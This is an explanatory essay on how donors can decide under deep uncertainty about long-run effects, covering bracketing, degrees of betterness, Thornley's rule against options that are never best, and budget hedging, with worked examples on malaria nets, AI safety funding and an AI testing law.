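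The exception is when the unknowns in two grants offset each other. St Jules imagines one grant worth between −1 and +2 and another always worth 1 minus the first. Neither grant alone is clearly positive or negative, but together they are worth +1 under every probability function. He admits that exact cancellation is unrealistic. Approximate cancellation might work for bed nets, where donors worry about the effects of a larger population. He suggests pairing charities that save lives with family planning to keep the population about the same size. A partner for the testing law is harder to think of. The clueless member would need to know that another grant's long-run effects run opposite to the law's, without knowing what either set of effects is.

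### Why passing may not make a grant better

Suppose the board finds a research grant worth +1 on all three views, including under every probability function the clueless member accepts. The grant passes unanimity, while the testing law fails. The board still may not have a reason to choose the grant over the law. The near-term member prefers the law by 9. The harm-avoiding member values the law at −20 and so prefers the grant by 21. The clueless member can't rank them. On DiGiovanni's single moral view, a small grant with a positive sign was no better than a campaign without a positive sign, and adding more views doesn't change that.

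As before, the grant can also lose its sign if it hires people away from another project, here a foundation that was about to lobby for the testing law. With several views, it can gain an objector as well:

| View | Grant alone | Grant that stops the law |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | +1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Clueless | +1 | −1,199 to +1,001 |
| Harm-avoiding | +1 | 1 + 20 = +21 |

The near-term member now objects, and the clueless member reaches no verdict. In DiGiovanni's version, the other decision-maker shares your values and differs only in their beliefs, and the two of you can't coordinate. So even people who agree completely about ethics can make it indeterminate whether each other's projects do more good than harm. A board that could coordinate with the other foundation might avoid this by hiring someone else.

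DiGiovanni also concludes that a donor can lack an impartial reason to take time to learn. Suppose that a donor who studies AI policy for five years will end up funding the +1 grant, but without studying would fund a campaign worth anywhere from −20 to +40. Studying then changes the result by between −39 and +21, so she has no impartial reason to study, even if her values stay the same and the studying itself does no damage. He calls the picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify learning. A donor whose studies might turn up something worth more than +40 under every function would have a reason to continue.

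These results depend on how much importance the test gives to doing nothing. St Jules thinks rationality requires donors to reject a portfolio if another is at least as good on every plausible view and better on one. He also favors portfolios that beat doing nothing on every view, but describes this as more of a personal preference. Giving doing nothing this special status is hard to reconcile with consequentialism, since consequentialists usually see no basic moral difference between acting and failing to act. The harm-avoiding member does see such a difference, so unlike her consequentialist colleagues, she has a reason to use doing nothing as the benchmark.

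## Deciding only on the effects or views that give a verdict

A donor can't tell how malaria nets will affect the world over the next thousand years, but she knows how they help a child who sleeps under one. Many people think she should act on the effects she knows and ignore the rest. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and a fourth author turn this intuition into an exact rule, which they call *bracketing*.

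A donor who brackets leaves an effect out only because she can't tell which option it favors, so it gives her no reason to choose either. She doesn't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, and she doesn't care less about people because they live far away or far in the future.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified choice between malaria nets and Make-A-Wish that affects three beneficiaries. The nets would save a child, which is worth 10 to that child, and Make-A-Wish would grant a sick child a wish worth 1. Future generations, taken together as the third beneficiary, get −100 if the world runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The donor gives running out a probability of 0.3 if she funds the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she funds the nets, because they may lead to a larger population.

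> Make-A-Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
>
> Nets, at 0.3: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
>
> Nets, at 0.8: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

By maximality, the two donations are incomparable. If the donor leaves out future generations, the nets win by 10 to 1.

### Two ways to leave people out

In *bottom-up bracketing*, the donor considers each beneficiary separately and leaves out anyone for whom one option is better on some of her probability functions and worse on others. She then adds up the effects on everyone else and compares the totals by maximality.

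In *top-down bracketing*, a decision-maker looks for groups of beneficiaries whose total welfare she can compare under options A and B. Each such group is a *bracket-set*, and it is *maximal* if no larger bracket-set contains it. A ranks above B if A is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

Both methods favor the nets in the example above, but they can disagree. Suppose the donor has no idea whether it will rain, so her probability of rain runs all the way from 0 to 1, and two options would affect three people like this:

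| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it rains | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it stays dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if it rains | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it stays dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ana is better off under A whatever the weather. A is better for Ben only if the probability of rain is above two thirds, and better for Cleo only if it is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Ben and Cleo, so the donor considers only Ana and picks A. Top-down bracketing keeps all three because their total is higher under B (20) than under A (11) in any weather, so the donor picks B.

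Bottom-up bracketing therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its total is higher however things turn out. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. They also consider a repair in which the donor uses the overall total whenever it gives a verdict, and bottom-up bracketing only when it doesn't. But suppose she also considers a fourth person, Dan, whose prospects are unclear enough to make the overall total unclear. Under the repaired rule, she leaves out Ben and Cleo along with Dan and picks A again, although B is still plainly better for Ben and Cleo together.

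The top-down version also has an odd implication. Suppose Ana has a twin with the same prospects, and a charity assigns Ana and Ben to one office and the twin and Cleo to another. Each office can compare the options only for the twin in its care, so both recommend A. Headquarters considers all four people and recommends B. The authors accept this because the strong reason for B appears only when someone considers Ben and Cleo together.

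Top-down bracketing may also give no verdict. In Clifton's example, a campaign persuades people to eat fewer animal products. This spares farmed animals, but less farming leaves more wild habitat, so there may also be more wild animals, whose lives may be bad. If nobody can weigh the two effects against each other, one maximal bracket-set built around the farmed animals favors the campaign and another built around the wild animals opposes it.

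### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can rank three options in a circle. Let the weather be as uncertain as before:

| | Ana | Ben, if it rains | Ben, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben, so the choice depends on the effect on Ana, which favors A. It is also unclear whether B or C is better for Ben, and the effect on Ana favors B. But C is better than A for Ben in any weather, by at least 8, which outweighs Ana's loss of 2. So A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. MacAskill raised the same problem for donors who rely on some moral views when others give no verdict.

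For a single choice, Kollin and colleagues change the rule for picking from a ranking, so that the donor should reject an option only if another option *covers* it. One option covers another if it ranks above that option and above everything that option outranks. None of A, B and C covers another, so she may choose any of them. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of A to the menu, she must reject the copy because A covers it.

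A series of offers is harder to handle. Suppose the donor holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for the slightly worse copy of A. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. She plans by working backward. At the last step she would take C over A, so at the middle step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her first choice is therefore between the copy and B. The copy ranks higher, so she accepts it, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

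One proposed way to avoid this is for the donor to compare overall totals before she leaves anyone out. She first rules out any plan that requires her to choose an option with a lower total than another available option under every probability function. C has a higher total than both A and the copy of A under every function, so she can neither take the copy nor keep A until the end. That leaves B and C, and she chooses B because it is better for Ana. To avoid the trap, she has to choose B over the copy, even though bracketing ranks the copy higher when she compares only those two.

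Kollin, Clifton and their coauthors aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. A donor may learn something that lets her compare effects she used to leave out, but their rule doesn't always give her a reason to learn it. Much of what funders do about AI is pay for research into what works, so they would need a better version of the rule.

### What counts as one beneficiary

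The malaria example treats future generations as a single beneficiary. If the donor treats each future person as a separate beneficiary, she may no longer reach a verdict, because almost anything she does changes who will be born.

Suppose option A saves a child, which is worth 1. If civilization survives, A also leads to the birth of Nora, while option B leads to the birth of Omar instead. Either would have a life worth 10, and a person who never exists gets 0. The donor puts the chance of survival between 0.2 and 0.8 under each option and has no idea which option makes it higher. A is better for Nora and B is better for Omar under every function, so bottom-up bracketing leaves nobody out. The difference between A and B then runs:

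> from 1 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −5
>
> to 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +7

The top-down version does no better, because the child and Nora form a maximal bracket-set that favors A, while the child and Omar form one that favors B.

Now suppose the units are regions of space and time. One is the town where either Nora or Omar would live in 2500. That region has a 0.2 to 0.8 chance of containing a happy life under either option, so the difference between A and B for the region runs from −6 to +6. The donor leaves the region out and chooses A because of the effect on the child.

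Clifton thinks regions are much more likely than persons to give donors usable advice, but he also thinks regions don't seem to matter morally. This is awkward because the justification for leaving out an effect was supposed to be that it gives no *moral* reason either way. Philosophers who compare infinite worlds face a similar choice of units. Amanda Askell keeps persons as the units and accepts that many worlds are incomparable.

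DiGiovanni finds moments of people's lives more plausible as units than either. Whole lives are hard to predict, since even a nasty cut might teach someone to wear shoes and save her from a worse one. If the units are moments, a donor can count the pain of the cut and leave out the rest of the person's life. But whether Nora's happy moments occur depends on the donor's choice, just as her existence does, so using moments doesn't solve the problem of future people.

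### Asking each person first

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the 2026 essay competition, argues that Kollin and his coauthors gave up the bottom-up version too easily. If altruism is concern for individuals, the donor should ask each person what they would prefer, given what she knows, and only then add up the answers. In the rain example, Ana objects to B, while Ben and Cleo object to neither option because each could reasonably pick either one for themselves. Nobody objects to A, so the donor should choose it.

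The essay supports this with a case from Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people contains exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at every level, so the overall pattern is unchanged even though every person is much better off. Impartial Partially concludes that adding people's welfare together before comparing their prospects can hide what matters most. The case does show that it matters who gets what, but it is less clear that this helps with Ana, Ben and Cleo, where the totals are finite and B's total is 9 higher in any weather.

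Aldred and Tremlett (2026) published the judges' comments in *Results*. DiGiovanni wrote that the essay had moved him toward the bottom-up version, although he would have liked more discussion of moments. Mogensen wasn't convinced that A is worse for nobody. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", then Twiggy is Cleo if it rains and Ben if it stays dry. Twiggy gets 0 under A either way, so choosing A is certain to leave Twiggy 20 worse off. Whether anyone has a complaint then depends on how the donor picks people out. This objection seems strong, because the donor knows for certain that either Ben or Cleo will lose 20 if she chooses A, and the only thing she doesn't know is which.

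A reader of the essay raised another difficulty. Suppose an action would get you a tasty snack, leave broken glass in the ground that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years, and change the long-run future in a way you can't assess. The unknown change might help or harm the injured person by more than the glass does, so on this view you leave that person out. Only the effect on you still counts, so you should take the snack. Impartial Partially replies that other moral rules forbid leaving the glass there. They may, but a theory of altruism should get such an easy case right without relying on other rules.

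Clifton found the essay well argued but wanted to know more about people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the donor chooses A and will never exist if the donor chooses B. If never existing counts as 0, Alice and everyone like her count in favor of A, and other possible people count in favor of B. The donor is then in the same position as she was with Nora and Omar.

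The author answers that people who never exist have no level of welfare, not even zero. Even so, the donor can't leave Alice out if her life would be terrible, since that is surely a reason against creating her. Suppose Alice's life would be worth −10, the probability that A leads to it could be anything from 0 to 1, and A also saves Mel from malaria, which is worth 5. A's expected value then ranges from −5 to +5. The author accepts that this gives no verdict and thinks none is called for, since Mel's interests favor A, Alice's oppose it, and nobody can say which matter more. If Alice's life might equally well be happy, the author leaves her out and decides by Mel's interests alone.

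St Jules suggested matching each possible person with a counterpart in the other outcome, for instance by shared ancestry, so the donor could compare Nora with Omar as if they were one person. The author rejects made-up counterparts because using them means giving up the concern for particular individuals that motivated the theory. The essay had promised advice, but DiGiovanni replied to the whole exchange that bracketing may be the right theory even if it rarely tells anyone what to do, and that a donor who wants advice will have to look elsewhere.

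### Leaving out moral views

In October 2025 DiGiovanni proposed doing the same with moral views. If a view that gives no verdict keeps the average of a donor's views from giving one, the donor can leave that view out. This doesn't require dividing the future into persons or regions.

He asks whether it is wrong to kick a puppy. An outraged bystander who works on AI safety might work harder, which could raise or lower the risk of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kick does the puppy 1 unit of harm and has a one in a million chance of motivating the bystander, whose extra work would be worth a billion units if it helps and minus a billion if it backfires. If the chance that her work helps is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, its expected value is anywhere from −200 to +200. Subtracting the harm to the puppy gives −201 to +199, so a clueless consequentialist can't say that the kick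 is wrong.

The donor in his example gives this clueless view a weight of 0.9. She gives 0.05 to a view that brackets consequences and counts only the puppy, and 0.05 to "follow your conscience". Combining the clueless view with either of the others gives no verdict, because its enormous range swamps them. The other two views together imply that kicking the puppy is wrong. For moral views, a maximal bracket-set is a set that gives a verdict when its members are combined and isn't part of any larger set that does. These two views form the maximal bracket-set, so the donor shouldn't kick the puppy, even though she gives 90% of the weight to a view that permits it.

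DiGiovanni wants the rule to remain sensitive to how much is at stake, which approval voting isn't. Approval voting favored the AI testing law for the donor who gave 90% to the clueless view, 6% to the near-term view and 4% to the harm-avoiding one. If she leaves out the clueless view and averages the other two, which value the law at +10 and −20, she gets:

> 0.06 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = −0.2

She should therefore reject the law, and if the harm were only −10, she should support it.

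With more than two options, the pairwise verdicts can again form a circle. DiGiovanni first forbids every option that another option covers. He then gives each remaining option a score, which is the sum of its margins over the others, counting a defeat as a negative margin. MacAskill's objection to tie-breaking shows why the margins matter. The donor in that example was 99% confident that the bank beats the testing law by 100, but only the unlikely view, on which the law beats the bank by 1, could rank the training program. If that view puts the program halfway between the other two, the margins are:

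| | Against the law | Against the program | Against the bank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | | +0.005 | −98.99 | −98.985 |
| Program | −0.005 | | +0.005 | 0 |
| Bank | +98.99 | −0.005 | | +98.985 |

No option covers another, but the bank wins easily, as it should when nearly all the donor's confidence and nearly all the stakes favor it. This scoring works only if each pair has a single maximal bracket-set whose views share a common scale. Otherwise, DiGiovanni permits every option that no other option covers.

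It isn't always obvious what counts as one moral view, either. In an example that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer named Elena finds a dangerous flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. If she treats virtue ethics as one view and a slightly partial consequentialism as another, she may do either. If she splits each of them in two, separating honesty from loyalty and impartial concern from partial concern, only one option is permissible. One contestant would accept a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate way of dividing the views, which would yield fewer verdicts. The verdict against kicking the puppy would survive, since hardly any plausible view recommends kicking it, but plausible views disagree more on most policy questions.

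*Impartial Partially* also points out a tension in DiGiovanni's position. He defends leaving out a view that gives no verdict by arguing that someone who holds it has no complaint about either choice. The same reasoning would let a donor leave out Ben and Cleo. Yet his rule for views is top-down, so a view with no preference of its own can still affect the result when combined with others.

### Judging AI interventions by people now alive

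A donor who leaves out the far future may still have reason to fund work on AI. Many people who work on AI think it could kill everyone within a few decades, including the children who now sleep under malaria nets. A reader made this point to Clifton, and DiGiovanni answered that the donor still has to ask whether any particular intervention lowers the risk cheaply enough, or at all.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. If Greaves and MacAskill's minimum of 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion applies to this catastrophe, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves:

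> 8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives

This would be a positive sign even without counting any future people. Kollin and colleagues consider the confidence behind such estimates unjustified, and cite the philosopher Simon Friederich on how efforts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals may weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens may help someone build a weapon, and warnings about a danger may give bad actors ideas. They use these examples against claims about the far future, but the examples also bear on near-term effects, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague would kill people alive today.

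If the $1 billion might instead *raise* the risk by 0.0005 points, the result ranges from 40,000 lives lost to 80,000 saved. Every living person's risk of death then changes by the same tiny, unclear amount, so the donor has to leave nearly all of them out. The few who remain have something definite to gain or lose, such as the staff whose salaries she pays. A good job is worth far more to them than a 0.0005-point change in their risk of death, so if nobody else is clearly affected, the project counts as better than doing nothing under either version of bracketing. As with the snack and the broken glass, this positive verdict is no reason to think the project makes anyone safer.

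So the case for AI work based on people now alive depends on whether its effect on their risk is clear, which varies by intervention. The testing law does fairly well by this standard. If it protects someone from a ruinous scam, she gains more than she could lose from a tiny unknown change in her risk of death, so she stays in the calculation. So does a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed because the law delayed a system that would have caught it. People can study both effects within a few years and estimate which is larger.

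The campaign to slow AI is harder to judge, because it affects living people in two large and opposite ways. If faster AI progress would save eight million lives a year through new medicines, a one-year delay would lead to eight million more deaths, or 0.1% of everyone alive. The delay is then good for living people as a group only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of extra safety research would cut that chance from 10% to 9% should support the delay, but someone who expects reckless companies to use the year to catch up may think the delay raises the chance.

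DiGiovanni is skeptical that anyone can settle this, because whether an intervention prevents an AI catastrophe or causes one depends on unfamiliar processes that leave little evidence. Still, the question is much narrower than the one about everyone who will ever live, because it concerns a few companies and governments over perhaps twenty years. Forecasters can also check at least some of their intermediate predictions. A donor who trusts forecasters on whether a slowdown would hold, and who has some evidence that safety methods work on current systems, could reasonably reach a verdict on this question without having one about effects in the year 3000.

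That advantage shrinks if superintelligent AI could keep people alive for centuries, because people alive today would then live into the far future, and their prospects would be as unclear as the far future is. A donor who counts whole lives might have to exclude these people, though one who counts moments or regions could still count their next twenty years.

### A positive sign and the best use of money

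Even if AI safety work clearly helps living people, something else may help them more. At GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life saved, $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save about 222,000 children, if the charities could spend that much at the same cost per life.

| $1 billion spent on | Lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|
| Malaria nets | about 222,000 |
| AI safety, if it lowers the risk by 0.001 points | 80,000 |
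| AI safety, if its effect runs from 0.0005 points worse to 0.001 points better | −40,000 to +80,000 |

To match the nets, the AI work would have to lower the risk by about 0.0028 points. Since 0.001 was only a minimum, an optimist could easily believe a figure three times as high. If the calculation leaves out the long-run future, whether AI safety does more good than ordinary charity depends on estimates that nobody can make to within a factor of three.

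Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favors near-term causes over long-term ones, since people generally know more about the near future. DiGiovanni expects that if a donor left out the far future, the best work on animal welfare would also beat work on AI risk. He is less confident in this than in his doubts about whether AI interventions lower the risk at all.

The effects of near-term causes can be unclear too. Suppose a welfare reform removes between 5% and 30% of the suffering of farmed chickens but makes chicken more expensive, so some customers switch to fish and shrimp. If the extra suffering among fish and shrimp equals between 0.5% and 25% of what the chickens suffered before, the net effect ranges from a 29.5% reduction in suffering to a 20% increase. Clifton warns that bracketing doesn't excuse donors from working out such knock-on effects.

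A donor who brackets moral views may still end up funding AI safety. Suppose she leaves out the clueless view but gives 1% to a view on which best guesses about the far future are good enough, and 99% to a view that counts only people now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a hundred lives, while $100 spent on nets saves about 0.02. Weighted by her confidence, the AI work does the equivalent of saving about 1 life and the nets about 0.02, so she funds AI safety because of a view to which she gives only 1%.

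DiGiovanni resists this, arguing that the two numbers aren't on the same scale because the reasons behind a guess about the far future are so much weaker than the reasons for saving a child. But the donor presumably gave the far-future view only 1% because the reasons for it are weak, so DiGiovanni seems to count the weakness twice. He says the comparison should be qualitative and admits that favoring the far future isn't obviously unreasonable.

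His own advice depends on how much someone would give up by acting on her views about the far future. If she is deciding how to spend her career, working on the far future would mean giving up a lot of near-term good, so he thinks she may choose the near-term cause. If a friend on the safety team at an AI company urgently needs her advice about strategy, thinking it over would take an afternoon, and he thinks she should give the advice that her views about the far future support.

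## Other standards weaker than robustness

A donor who brackets still applies maximality to the remaining effects, so a single probability function that ranks the options differently can leave her unable to say which is better. Some critics of DiGiovanni's argument accept that beliefs about the far future are imprecise but think these beliefs can give a donor more guidance than maximality allows. Two of the most developed proposals came from a competition in summer 2026.

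### The 2026 competition

In June the EA Forum invited essays on the argument from unawareness. Entrants could attack a premise, attack the step from the premises to the conclusion, or accept the conclusion and explain what an impartial altruist should still do. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000 on top of the ordinary prizes for a decisive objection, or for an original solution as promising as bracketing. One judge warned against dropping impartial altruism altogether. The judge argued that any plausible moral view implies that saving two drowning children is better than saving one, other things being equal, so everyone needs some way of counting consequences that doesn't bring cluelessness back.

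The Forum received 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". The judges didn't award the large prize, which remains open.

This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni judged criticisms of his own work, Mogensen had written the paper on malaria nets and Make-A-Wish, and Clifton had helped write the one on bracketing. The organizers had also said in advance that they would be pleasantly surprised if anyone met the standard. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize, and the writer Magnus Vinding shared second prize with the defense of bottom-up bracketing.

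### A choice between a pause and safety staff

In his comments on Thornley's essay, Clifton mentions someone who could keep working for a relatively responsible AI lab or leave and push for a pause in AI development. The foundation's board could face a similar choice between funding a campaign for a pause and paying for safety staff at a relatively careful AI company. It could also make a small research grant with a modest but certain benefit.

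Suppose two forecasts deserve weight. In one, companies would obey a pause and use the time well, and extra staff would mostly help their employer release products sooner. In the other, reckless companies would cheat, so it would be important to keep a careful company in the lead. With invented numbers, the options are worth:

| | Companies obey | Companies cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pause campaign | +6 | −2 |
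| Safety staff | −2 | +6 |
| Research grant | +1 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The board's representor contains both forecasts and every weighted mixture of them. Only the research grant passes the robustness test. Maximality rules out doing nothing, because the grant is better under every probability function in the representor. It permits the other three options.

### Degrees of justification

Vinding's main objection to maximality is that a single outlier can prevent one option from counting as better than another. He imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. Doing nothing prevents none of the torture, while the expected effect of another action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, the two options are incomparable. Most evidence would leave that verdict unchanged, but a trivial amount would make the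 action better if it moved the bottom of the range just above zero.

He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If A beats B under every function, A is fully better, which he scores as 1. If neither beats the other in this way, one simple formula is:

> degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The pause campaign's range, from −2 to +6, has a midpoint of 2 and a half-width of 4. Doing nothing is always worth 0, so the campaign scores (2 − 0) / (4 + 0) = 0.5 against it. This score equals the share of the campaign's range above zero, three quarters, minus the share below, one quarter. The safety staff also score 0.5. The foundation's earlier campaign, which ranged from −20 to +40, would score about 0.33.

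Although the research grant scores 1 against doing nothing, the pause campaign beats it in a direct comparison, scoring (2 − 1) / (4 + 0) = 0.25. Vinding warns against ranking options by their scores against doing nothing, since a tiny certain benefit would then rank above an action with an enormous upside and a tiny possible loss. Under his formula, either large project is better than the grant, though only weakly, and the board has no reason to choose between the campaign and the staff.

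The formula also lets a donor keep some of her confidence in near-term benefits. Suppose malaria nets do 10 units of good now, and their unknown effects could add or subtract up to 1,000. The nets then score 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, so uncertainty about the long run weakens the case for them without removing it. But if the worst unknown effect were 2% worse, at −1,020 instead of −1,000, the total would run from −1,010 to +1,010 and the score would be zero, which would remove the whole case.

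Clifton makes a similar objection. He thinks the boundaries of a representor are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice, so nobody could say whether one option is better than another even to some degree. For example, the board may be unsure how badly the pause campaign could go. If the bottom of the campaign's range is −4 instead of −2, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At −6 the score is 0, and at −8 it is about −0.14.

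Vinding replies that if the ends of the range are vague, the score is vague too, and a comparison should be unclear when the score is near zero. But a high score remains high if the vagueness is small compared with the range. DiGiovanni doubts that it is small. Once he takes unawareness into account, he sees no reason to think the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom. Vinding thinks there is a reason for at least some strategies, such as doing research that improves these estimates, or building up money and skilled people that altruists can redirect later, because he finds the arguments for them stronger than the arguments against them. This relies on the kind of judgment about the balance of arguments that DiGiovanni says people can't make.

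The formula also uses only the two most extreme values, so one outlier can reverse the result, as the bottom of −8 does, even though Vinding objects to letting one extreme function veto a comparison. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this outlier problem against any rule that uses only the highest and lowest expected values. Vinding suggests that a better formula might give more weight to better-supported functions, but leaves this for future work. A reader of his essay doubted that anyone could build such a formula, arguing that if one function were more plausible than another, the less plausible one wouldn't belong in the representor.

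Clifton also points out that consequences the donor can't affect may change the ranking. Suppose there are three forecasts. Project A is worth 4, 0 and 0 under them, and project B is worth 1 under each. A's midpoint is 2 and B's is 1, so A ranks higher. Now include somebody else's research program, which will go ahead whatever the donor does and is worth 0, 4 and 0. The totals are then:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Midpoint |
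|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plus the other program | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B plus the other program | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

B now ranks higher, although the donor's choice makes the same difference as before. Vinding replies that the program does change what the donor should expect from the total, and that this oddity may be easier to accept than the torture case. Clifton prefers to subtract B's value from A's under each forecast and then take the midpoint. The differences are 3, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of 1, so A ranks higher with or without the other program. This version can rank three options in a circle, although he isn't sure that degrees of betterness have to avoid circles.

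Mogensen had a more basic question about the proposal. Maximality is supposed to settle whether someone should prefer A to B, which seems to be a yes-or-no question, and he wasn't sure how an answer of 0.5 relates to it. The board has the same difficulty, because it has to vote for or against the campaign. Vinding suggests that donors should bet on the best-justified strategies in proportion to how well justified they are, which works better for dividing a budget than for a single vote.

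### Ruling out options that are never best

Thornley keeps maximality but applies it to a longer list of options. Suppose you know next to nothing about some claim X, so your probabilities for it range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. You can take a bet that pays 100 if X is true, a bet that pays 100 if X is false, or a sure 40. Each bet has an expected value below 40 under some of these probabilities, so maximality lets you take the 40.

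But taking the 40 is never the best choice. Whatever probability *p* you give to X, one of the bets has at least an even chance of paying out, so it is worth at least 50. You could also flip a fair coin to decide which bet to take:

> ½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

The coin flip is worth 50 under every function, so by maximality it is better than the sure 40. Elga's pair of bets works much the same way. A sure 60 would be different, because it beats the coin flip and is the best option when *p* is close to one half.

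This holds generally if the number of options is finite and the representor contains every weighted mixture of its members. For any option that is never best, some random mixture of the others is then better under every function. If an option alone is best under some function, no mixture can be better under that function. So Thornley proposes that donors must not choose an option that is never best, and may choose one that alone is best under at least one function. To find a permissible option, a donor can take the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, and choose whichever option is best under them.

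If this argument works, DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true, because an impartial donor has reason to prefer some mixtures to some ordinary options. Thornley also thinks one of the premises looks false even without considering mixtures. In the original example, the bets save 100 lives and the safe option saves one. It seems wrong to choose the safe option, even though neither bet beats it under every function.

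To apply the rule to the board's choice, let *t* be the weight on the forecast in which companies obey. The pause campaign is worth 8*t* − 2 and the safety staff are worth 6 − 8*t*. For any *t*, at least one of them is worth 2 or more, and a coin flip between them is worth 2. The research grant is worth +1, so it is never best. Thornley's rule therefore forbids the grant, which is the only option on the list that passes the robustness test. It permits the pause campaign and the safety staff, which both fail the test, and doesn't recommend either over the other.

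Adding one more forecast can undo this result. Suppose that in a third forecast, both large projects draw money and attention into the race to build AI, and each is worth −3. The research grant is then best under that forecast, so the board may choose it again. A board that takes unawareness seriously will find it hard to rule out every forecast of this kind. One reader noted that as a representor gets more varied, the rule excludes fewer options, so the most clueless people get the least guidance.

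Thornley's test for options that are never best compares an option with its *flanking variants*, which are slightly larger and slightly smaller versions of it. If you are thinking of giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, for example, the variants could be giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. It is hard to see how reflecting on your present evidence could persuade you that $5 is better than both, so Thornley concluded that giving $5 is never best.

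A reader pointed out that a cent may make no difference, in which case the three donations are tied. An option that never comes out strictly ahead of its neighbors may still be tied for best. In the betting example, a sure 50 is never the only best option, but the coin flip is also worth exactly 50, so nothing beats the sure 50 under every function. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work for ruling out actions. Donors instead have to ask whether reflection could lead them to judge an action at least tied for best among all their options, which Thornley admits is much harder.

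Another reader had asked why the test wouldn't exclude every donation to every charity. Thornley answered that extreme options, such as giving away all your money, could pass because there is no larger donation to compare them with. But you can give all your money a millisecond earlier or later, and if those count as separate options, the test might exclude even the extreme ones.

Clifton calls the essay's argument "really neat" but has three reservations. First, he isn't sure that people can tell which real strategies are best under some function, because so many are available. Second, he doubts that being best under one function counts for much in a strategy's favor. Staying at the responsible lab might be best under one function but terrible under another, where the best option is leaving to push for a pause. Third, he would hesitate to let such thin support override other moral views.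 If common-sense morality strongly favors an action that is never best by impartial standards, he thinks the action should at least be permissible overall. Thornley agrees that it could be, once the donor accounts for her moral uncertainty.

Clifton's third reservation is that nobody should have to prefer a mixture to an option when neither part of the mixture is better than that option. As with the two sealed envelopes, the board would prefer the coin flip to the research grant, but once the coin landed, it would have no preference between the grant and the project it had to fund. Thornley accepts that this is awkward, but points out that the rule never requires anyone to flip a coin, and that the coin flip is only a way to show what is wrong with the grant.

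The board may also know that some mixture beats an option without knowing which mixture. One reader argued that an alternative nobody has found can't make a choice wrong. Thornley replied with a case in which you remember working out that some third option was better than B but not better than A, and you have forgotten what that option was. It still seems wrong to choose B. The reader found this harder to dismiss than expected.

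### Splitting the budget

The board doesn't have to flip a coin, because it can give half its budget to each large project. This is hedging, and the idea predates the competition. If half the money does half as much good or harm, the result is:

| | Companies obey | Companies cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Half a pause campaign | +3 | −1 |
| Half the safety staff | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

Neither project has a determinate sign on its own, but together they are worth +2 under both forecasts and every mixture of them. The combination therefore passes the robustness test and also beats the research grant. Unlike the coin flip, it leaves the board nothing to regret after the decision, because the board funds both projects whatever happens.

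A donor who can add up a grant's values across her moral views gains little from hedging. Hedging helps the board more because it has no weights for combining its forecasts. If it splits the budget between the two projects, the overall effect is positive under every forecast, which is not true of either project alone.

St Jules builds a larger hedge from three charitable causes whose effects on one another are unclear. Each cause clearly helps its own beneficiaries but might harm others. He spends one unit on global health, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals. The worst cases for each group are:

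| | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on global health | +100 | −300 | −50 |
| 4 units on farmed animals | −40 | +400 | −400 |
| 5 units on wild animals | −50 | −50 | +500 |
| Total | +10 | +50 | +50 |

Every group comes out ahead even if all the worst cases occur together. The calculation doesn't require weighing one group's welfare against another's.

This approach does require knowing how bad the worst cases are. If work on farmed animals could harm wild animals by 125 per unit instead of 100, the harm from the four units could reach 500, and the total for wild animals would fall to −50. St Jules could offset the extra harm by spending more on wild animals, but only after finding out about it.

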